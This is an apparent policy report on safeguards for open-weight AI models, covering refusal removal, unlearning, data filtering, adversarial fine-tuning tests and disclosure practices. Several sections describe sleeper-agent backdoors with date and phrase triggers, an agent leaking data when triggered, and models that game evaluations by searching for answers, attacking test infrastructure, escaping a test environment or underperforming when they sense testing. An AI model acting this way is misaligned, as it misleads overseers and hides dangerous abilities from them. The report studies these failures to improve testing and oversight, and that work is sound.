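People can easily remove refusals from published weights. Casper and colleagues report that even the best fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds what Jain and colleagues in 2023 called a "wrapper" around unchanged abilities. A little more training removes the wrapper. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident, so a firm that has adapted an open-weight model cannot assume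 that the adapted version still refuses what the original refused.

Refusals are still worth having. They work for the many people who use an open-weight model unmodified, often through an inference provider, and they stop casual users who wouldn't look for an altered copy. But relying on refusals alone when deciding to release a model means assuming that nobody will remove them.

### Unlearning

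Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself from a model that already has it. This appeals to developers because it avoids the cost of a new pretraining run.

Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random pattern, while other text produces the same activations as before. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activations for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers receive no useful information.

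Both methods can make a model look ignorant while barely affecting its other abilities. In the tests for *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions. But O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on encyclopaedia articles, which contained nothing about biological weapons. Apparently the knowledge was still in the weights, and circuit breaking had only blocked the usual way of reaching it.

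Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, in that models with it had trouble answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Models with both protections were also more resistant to prompts that contained worked examples of the forbidden answers. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then supplied the relevant passage, every defence failed, alone or combined. Combining the two makes sense for a developer that doesn't rely on them to stop a determined attacker.

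The same team also tried to fill the gap with false information. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them guess.

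### Training against tampering

Because ordinary safeguards are so easy to remove, researchers began training models to resist attempts to remove them. The best-known method, TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024), repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. The researchers hoped this would make the dangerous ability hard to recover through further training.

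Outside re-tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks, and that models treated with it wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

Other defences have had the same problem as TAR. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best result in tests by other people is several hundred steps. One reason is that developers train each method against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. The same caution applies to the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance*, because the defenders designed those attacks themselves, though they published the models, so others can run their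 own tests.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Casper and colleagues wondered whether such methods would last longer if developers applied them during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tried this, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. After every 50 ordinary steps, they inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting strongly medical text from the filtered documents.

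To measure durability, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained without a filter. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
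| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression made the attack take 20 times as long as it did with filtering alone, while unlearning after pretraining made it only about 50% longer. As the models grew, filtering alone became slightly easier to undo, but suppression became more than five times harder. If this trend continued, suppression would be especially hard to undo in the large models that cause the most concern. However, four small models are little evidence for the trend, and the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest.

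The side effects were modest. The largest model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one. It did somewhat worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and the loss was slightly larger than with filtering alone. Starting the suppression later in pretraining increased resistance further, but at 521 million weights it did more damage to biology and general knowledge. Starting it at the beginning of pretraining kept about 85% of the benefit.

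Two million tokens is still very little, about 1.5 million words, or fifteen novels. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can collect that much text from medical papers in an afternoon. It is also far less than the 300 million tokens that filtering alone withstood in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve as the model picks up style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific facts. The DETER models were also much smaller, so the unfiltered model that an attacker had to match knew little medicine to begin with. The suppressed models did score lower than the filtered ones on medical exam questions until the end of the attack.

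A measure of tamper resistance in tokens therefore means little unless the model, subject and test are also specified. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and in both studies, acting before or during pretraining worked better than repairing the model afterwards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in October 2026, is a rare example of filtering in a leading open-weight model. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes the model as its July predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

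Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software during this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping the general programming tasks. To measure the effect of the removal, it also tested a version trained with both left in.

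Moonshot used an in-house test, which it has not published, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The program's usual defences are switched on. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company reported these results:

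| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The released model is weaker than it would have been and far stronger than the one before. Both are true because Moonshot changed two things at once. The extra training raised the score and the filtering took some of the increase back:

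*gain from extra training = 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points*

*loss from filtering = 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points*

*net gain over Kimi K3 = 57.2 − 9.5 = 47.7 points*

Filtering cancelled about a sixth of the increase. Percentage points can understate a change near the top of a scale, and here the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker would notice the difference but would still succeed about four times out of five.

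AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is an argument from marginal risk, with the best closed models as the baseline. On Moonshot's own test, the filtering also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model, which attackers can already download, to below it. If these comparisons were all that mattered, the filtering would have been enough.

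Other tests rank the models differently. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports Cyber Index scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 64% for K3.1 Pro, 57% for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 41% for Kimi K3. AISI found the released model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest network, and called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. So even though Moonshot had filtered the released model, it was more capable than earlier open-weight models, at least at attacking whole networks.

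*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cyber tasks and that the testers had no need to jailbreak or alter it. Each successful attack cost about $42. For this kind of misuse, removing data was the only built-in safeguard with a measurable effect.

The filtering also came late. The *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the unwanted text, whereas K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. Moonshot kept certain material out of the later training but did not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The two scores for K3.1 Pro describe the model as released, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. It may not take much, since the predecessor's knowledge and the general programming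 skill are still there.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

Moonshot's result is partly due to timing, but a developer that filtered from the first day would still find hacking harder to filter than biological weapons. Dangerous biology depends heavily on particular facts, such as which mutation changed how a virus spreads. These facts appear in a limited number of papers with a distinctive vocabulary, so a keyword list can find most of those papers. A model without these facts can still be good at nearly everything people want from it.

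Breaking into software depends less on secret knowledge and more on general skill. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, write a small program to test the idea, and try again when it fails. A programmer who fixes bugs does the same work until the last step, so removing every text with the word "exploit" would still leave examples of these skills in the training data. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open question for filtering, along with the broader question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

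Reinforcement learning makes this harder. A computer can automatically check whether a program works, so a model can improve at programming by trial and error without reading anyone's instructions. Computers can check cyberattacks in much the same way. Feedback from a wet laboratory is slower and more expensive, and a language model cannot learn how a biological virus behaves by practicing with text alone.

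Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, and this weakness also matters more for hacking than for biology. In biology, the attacker has to find the missing passage and supply it, whereas in hacking much of what the model needs is already in the target's code. Moonshot's test gives the model the source code and a hint, so it resembles the open-book questions on which filtered models did well.

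Biology is still a difficult case because it overlaps with medicine, which is why the DETER models lost some of their biology knowledge. A vaccine researcher also needs many of the same facts as an attacker, but a developer can offer that researcher a separate, fully capable model. Rathi and Radford suggest this for hosted models, with the filtered version for the public and the full version for trusted users. A developer could also publish the filtered weights and host the full version.

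The same split is less appealing for programming. Removing much more of the hacking skill would probably weaken debugging and low-level programming, which are among the main reasons people choose such a model. It would also take the skill from defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review, but a model has to be able to find flaws to help with that.

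## Testing the model as others could change it

Before a release, developers usually send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer publishes, while a determined attacker will retrain it. In their tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on a set of long questions about producing biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and gave the model extra practice in biology, it scored above 20%, which is OpenAI's rough estimate of a human expert's score.

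The first score measures the model's willingness and the second measures its ability. Willingness is the easiest thing to change in a downloaded model, so a decision to publish weights has to be based on ability.

### How a worst-case test works

In a worst-case test, the developer plays the attacker. It first decides how skilled the attacker is, what data they can collect and how much they can spend. Within those limits it removes the model's refusals and strengthens its dangerous skills. It then measures how well the altered model does on dangerous tasks, or on harmless tasks that need the same skills.

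Tse and colleagues call this kind of testing a necessary step before an open release. They also want developers to estimate how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, and cite evidence that this difference increases with model size. A refusal test therefore misses more of the danger in a large model than in a small one.

Test results depend heavily on the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a developer that stops there has tested only against attackers with few resources. Attackers can also compress a model or merge it with another. Testing every kind of change would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip.

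Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test with hostile fine-tuning before release. They found no standard procedure for such tests and warn that developers can look good on ordinary tests by adding superficial safeguards. Tse and colleagues say developers should test again after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or how they release it. For example, further training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so the earlier results no longer applied.

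### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it substantially. OpenAI did the retraining with its own reinforcement learning tools, which were probably better than anything such an attacker would have.

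The team made the first altered version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on graduate-level science questions. The team then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking.

The biology version learned to use a web browser while it worked. It also trained on biology questions and on laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. OpenAI chose the protocols because the model trailed human experts most at finding such errors.

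| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on producing a biological threat | 20% | Above |
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below |
| Errors in protocols that are not online (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below |

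OpenAI compared these results with those of o3, a closed model that it had already judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the test of practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On these, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

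Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models helps estimate its marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other models already scored close to gpt-oss. Two of them, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, which raised the baseline during the study. OpenAI did not retrain the other models as an attacker would, so the comparison understates what they could do and exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added. For a developer deciding on a release, overestimating this risk is safer than underestimating it.

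The study also suggests that OpenAI's data filtering achieved so little because it left enough biology text for the model to learn from. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount, after removing refusals from both, and the two did about equally well in biology.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The team kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, which also included five simulated networks. The training raised the model's score on the professional-level puzzles slightly, by less than the margin of error, and left it about three points below o3's. No model took over any of the networks without help.

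Hacking practice added little because there were few easy improvements to make. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser helped the model make progress in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses that OpenAI's normal training had already worked on, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Later open-weight models plan much better over long tasks, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning for hacking is harmless.

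### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. As a result, OpenAI added training data on faulty protocols and built TroubleshootingBench, whose answers a model cannot find online.

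METR (2025) describes the review's narrow limits. The reviewers worked from an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a rehearsal on o4-mini. They could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to the unpublished draft.

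METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. The closed o3 had already passed the expert scores on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop that test from its criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. When METR asked what score would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

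Other researchers can therefore check how an altered gpt-oss compares with o3, but they cannot check whether o3 is below OpenAI's High threshold, which the argument depends on. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, launched less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology, so o3 may have been only slightly below the threshold.

OpenAI also left better-funded actors out of the review. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. Such a company would need no bad intentions, and it could raise far more money than the imagined attacker had.

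OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and placed the attacked versions below High. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, though they called their results noisy. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. The evidence supported that decision reasonably well for the attacker OpenAI had described, and no other developer of a leading open-weight model had published as much evidence at the time.

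### One success in ten attempts

Testers often report how frequently a single attempt succeeds. Someone with their own copy of a model can try as often as they like, with no host to limit or notice them. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is one minus the chance that all ten fail:

*1 − (0.9)^10 = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65%*

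If a model fails nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success passes 90% after 22 attempts. That failure rate is therefore little reassurance if failed attempts have no consequences.

Real results are harder to interpret because testers run few attempts. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. That suggests a success rate of 10%, but by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Over ten more attempts, the chance of at least one success would then be anywhere from roughly 2.5% to more than 99%. Ten failures in a row would also prove little, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

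Attempts are also rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a program once will probably misunderstand it the same way again. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with a second number, α:

*chance of success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the same as before. If α is 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to only about three independent ones, so when *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 28% instead of 65%. The team fitted this formula to gpt-oss's results on the professional puzzles and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

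Whether 367 attempts are practical depends on the target. An attacker who is searching a downloaded program for flaws can run them all in private. On a live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, gets the attacker caught 20% of the time, and otherwise fails quietly. However long the attacker keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is then:

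*0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = one third*

An average over many tasks can mislead as well. A model that scores 10% on 100 puzzles may solve the same ten every time and never solve the other ninety, so repeated attempts would not raise its score. Others can calculate the effect of repeated attempts correctly only if testers publish the success rate for each task.

### Why the true ability may be higher

Test runs usually stop at a token limit, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a low limit can understate a model's abilities. Models needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks, and none completed its simulated network attack "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimated the length of the cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours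 with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Buying more tokens takes money but no expertise. In an earlier study of network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% without any particular skill from the operator.

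More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On a test of health advice, the models AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. OpenAI similarly found that having gpt-oss answer each biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not raise its score. Token limits are therefore probably a bigger problem for tests of hacking than for written tests of biology.

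Weak elicitation has the same effect as a low token limit. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through training, instructions and the software around it. Wallace and colleagues list several shortcomings in their elicitation. Their training dataset was small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try adding back the biology text that had been filtered out.

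The tools will also improve after release. The weights stay the same, but someone can later connect them to a better search engine, a laboratory database or a program that divides a long attack among several copies of the model. A worst-case test from August 2025 therefore covers the model only with the tools available then. A developer that publishes weights has to leave a safety margin for improvements that it cannot yet test.

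Tse and colleagues say that altering a model gives a tighter upper bound on its worst behaviour than questioning it does. Altering it does show more of what an attacker could get from clever prompts alone, but one team's failure to make a model dangerous does not establish an upper bound on what a better-funded team could do.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is if the model cheats. AISI describes models that looked up existing solutions online or attacked the test's infrastructure to find out how scoring worked. A score is therefore a trustworthy lower bound on a model's capability only once someone has checked how the model got it. AISI reviews runs by hand for this reason, and OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its puzzles.

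### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Hostile fine-tuning brings out abilities that the tester is looking for, but it can miss a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during testing and to behave harmfully when the context changed, for example when their instructions mentioned a different year. Such models, called sleeper agents, can pass standard safety tests.

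*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to an open-weight agent, a model that acts through software tools. An ordinary date in the agent's instructions was enough to make it send out data it should have kept private. A company could test this agent thoroughly one year and install it the next without ever seeing the behaviour.

Harmful changes may come from someone other than the original developer. Open-weight models often pass through several organisations that each retrain them, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for a single one to add something harmful. Models may also underperform in tests without anyone having planted a trigger. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

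A trigger that is even slightly unusual is practically impossible to guess. Gaperon-8B, a French and English language model, has a harmless trigger planted during pretraining, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^45 possible sequences of that length.

With access to the weights, investigators can search the model's activations as well as its answers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how Gaperon recognises the phrase. In the first 10% to 20% of its layers, the model combines the Latin tokens into a single internal signal. Someone who can see only the output would see no sign of this unless they happened to type the phrase.

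*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model's internals to look for triggers in models that other researchers had prepared. One model repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The search ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search pointed to role-play in archaic language. In both cases, an ordinary test with the same phrases would have found nothing wrong, but the internal search showed investigators where to look next.

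These searches are an advantage of open weights, but the researchers knew that each model had something to find. The language models in these examples were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. Finding nothing in a model a hundred times larger would not prove that nothing is there. For agents, *SilentCall* uses checks on what the agent does as it runs, which need neither the weights nor the training data. A company that cannot rule out a trigger can still inspect each action before the agent carries it out.

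## Publishing evidence that outsiders can check

A developer that publishes weights has to convince people it will never meet, such as a regulator in another country or a company deciding whether to host the model. They can download the weights and run their own tests, but the weights don't show what the developer filtered out of the training data, how hard it tried to break the model's safeguards, or which failures it already knows about. The developer has to publish this information in enough detail for a sceptical outsider to check.

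### What a release file should contain

Most open-weight models come with a model card, a page that documents the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three quarters had fields on safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions in which the safeguards fail. Popular models were no better documented than others. The study counted safety-related keywords, so it measured how often cards mention a subject, not how well they cover it.

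Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that starts with a model's origins: which earlier models it came from, and which models' answers it learned to imitate. A host could then see where the model's refusals came from and which flaws it might have inherited. A file that lets outsiders check a safety claim needs more than that:

| Part of the file | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Origins | Earlier models it was built on or trained to imitate |
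| Training data | Main sources, languages and amount |
| Filtering rules | What the developer removed, at which stage, how, and how much |
| Test design | Tasks, instructions, tools, number of attempts, token limits and scoring |
| Decision rule | The score that would have stopped the release, fixed before testing |
| Raw results | The outcome of every attempt, with transcripts where they are safe to share |
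| Effect of modification | Scores after removing refusals and after fine-tuning, with the data and budget used |
| Known failures | Wordings, languages or conditions in which a safeguard fails |
| Fingerprints and signature | Proof that the published files are the ones tested |

The list includes the decision rule because OpenAI kept its thresholds for gpt-oss private. Filtering rules are also often missing. Casper and colleagues find that model cards often omit how much data was removed and how much computing was used for filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported both figures, which shows that developers can publish them.

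All of this evidence should be in one place. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used both people and an AI agent to search for what Alibaba had made public. The people found information the agent had missed on 16 of 100 topics, the agent found information the people had missed on another 16, and a regulator with less time would miss more.

### Matching the tests to the published weights

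Test results are useful only if they describe the same weights that people download. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, can confirm this. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

The tester calculates a code, called a fingerprint, for each file and lists these codes in its report. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation, and if the codes match, they have the same files as the tester. The list should also cover the small files that come with the weights, such as the template that formats a conversation, because these can change how the model behaves.

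Fingerprints don't show who made the list, so someone who uploads an altered model can upload a matching list with it. The developer can guard against this by adding a digital signature to the list, made with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the developer's own website. A testing institute can sign its report in the same way.

A signature reveals changes made to a model after signing, but not a hidden trigger planted before. Harmless changes, such as compressing a model to fit a smaller chip, also alter its fingerprint, so a compressed copy needs at least some new tests. People who use a model through an inference provider never see the files, so they depend on the provider to say which version it runs. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 neither DeepSeek nor Meta had published a policy for numbering and retiring versions, which made it harder for users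 to know which one they were using.

### From a bare statement to replication

Safety claims come with very different amounts of support. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Trust the developer, or not | "We removed hacking data" |
| Reported score | Compare it with the developer's other scores | Moonshot's private exploit test |
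| Detailed record | Check the counting and look for cheating | Results and transcripts for every task |
| Repeatable test | Run the same test on the same weights | IBM's published risk tests |
| Independent replication | See whether the claim holds when another team uses its own methods | The outside re-tests of TAR |

Replication with new attacks provides stronger evidence than repeating the original test. Other teams found weaknesses in TAR, the method for training models to resist tampering, by using different attacks from its inventors. Repeating the inventors' attacks would probably have given the same encouraging result.

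Tests designed by outsiders also help, though they may measure something other than what the developer claims. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with the firm's own test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another December project, in which open-weight models did worst when acting as autonomous agents. Both are useful to a company that plans to run a model unmodified, but a refusal score can't confirm that a developer's filtering worked or that the result would survive fine-tuning.

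### What Moonshot's exploit test leaves open

Moonshot disclosed more than most developers. It explained why it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and at which stages, outlined its exploit test, and scored an unfiltered version for comparison. Maier calls this comparison rare and suggests asking other developers for the same. But Moonshot published the comparison in a launch post, with no technical report, and the test is private.

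Maier doesn't give the number of tasks, but the scores suggest it. All four that Moonshot reported are what a test of 21 tasks would produce:

*7/21 = 33.3%, 17/21 = 81.0%, 18/21 = 85.7%, 19/21 = 90.5%*

Multiples of 21, such as 42, would also fit, but no other number below 200 would. If there were 21 tasks, the released version succeeded on two fewer than the unfiltered one and one fewer than DeepSeek's model. On similar tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 58% to 95% for the released version and from 70% to 99% for the unfiltered one. Filtering may therefore have had a much larger effect than Moonshot reported, or no effect.

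Outsiders also need to know the test conditions. Constantin reports that in August the earlier Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's exploit test uses recently disclosed flaws, and working attacks on some of them may be online, so it matters whether the model could search the internet and whether anyone read the transcripts. Moonshot knows about this problem, since it gave zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the answers on a financial analysis test. Maier finds the rule reasonable but points out that Moonshot both applied it and benefited from it.

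The largest gap in the evidence is that Maier's account mentions no attempt to train the missing ability back into the model, which a serious attacker would try early on. The weights came out in November, so anyone can attempt it. But outsiders don't have the unfiltered version to compare with, and Moonshot can't publish that without defeating the purpose of the filtering.

Four disclosures would settle most of this:

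- **Results for each task**, from both versions, with transcripts. These would show whether the 9.5-point difference is more than chance.
- **The filtering rules**, and how much material they removed at each stage.
- **A retraining curve**, showing both versions' scores after fine-tuning on increasing amounts of security material. If the released model caught up within a few hundred steps, the filtering would be little protection. If it were still behind after hundreds of millions of tokens, the filtering would be a real obstacle.
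- **Both versions' scores on a test that Moonshot did not write.** An outside institute could run the unfiltered version on Moonshot's own machines, so that its weights never leave the company.

No public exploit test was hard enough to measure Anthropic's Mythos Preview when it was released, but academic researchers have since produced two suitable tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitGym contains 898 cases based on real flaws. In each, the model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn that input into a working attack. With that many cases, a drop of 9.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. NIST reports that UK AISI and CAISI have already run Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so there is an outside baseline for the model's successor.

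### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the broadest survey of what developers disclose. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they built their main model, what they know about its risks, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores.

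The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the questions, because the researchers made many of them stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Safety tests were a particular weakness. Four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM released the code and instructions needed to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards.

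The five companies whose main model had open weights averaged 50, and the other eight averaged 35. Much of the open-weight companies' lead comes from IBM, which had the highest score in the Index's history. The other four averaged 39. The table shows their total scores and the share of points each earned in three areas.

| Developer | Total | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Properties of training data |
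|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (US) | 95 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | 66 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 32 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta (US) | 31 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Alibaba (China) | 26 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a developer that publishes weights will be open about anything else. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list, though doing so was relatively easy for IBM. It sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and its model cost about $10 million, far less than a leading model. The Index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could score well by carefully documenting a dangerous model. It covers models from the first half of 2025 and does not score Moonshot or Z.ai.

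### Reporting in the United States, China and Europe

What developers publish varies more within each region than between regions. Among American developers, IBM published nearly everything and OpenAI published its attacks on gpt-oss, but Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Meta had published a safety framework describing what level of risk would be too high, but *Beyond the Binary* notes that it did not publish an assessment of its new models against that framework, and that the framework did not commit it to doing so.

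Chinese reporting matters most for current open-weight models because most of the capable ones are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In 2025, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba disclosed risk thresholds. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the models that Chae and colleagues studied, and their model cards mentioned safety relatively rarely. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't refer to it. More recently, Moonshot published its comparison with and without filtering, and Z.ai explained why it was delaying GLM-5.3. Each company chose what to reveal, so a foreign regulator still can't compare the two models' risks from their announcements.

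In Europe, the French company Mistral scored 18 on the Index, though for a closed model. *Beyond the Binary* found that Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type in, but no tests of dangerous capabilities. By contrast, Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with the training data and code. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's comparison included the full recipe for its data. Publishing the data lets outsiders see what a model learned from, but they still need to test what it can do.

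Laws now require some of these disclosures, but the laws differ by country and often apply only to the largest models. The comparisons above mostly reflect what companies chose to publish.

### Does publishing a safeguard weaken it?

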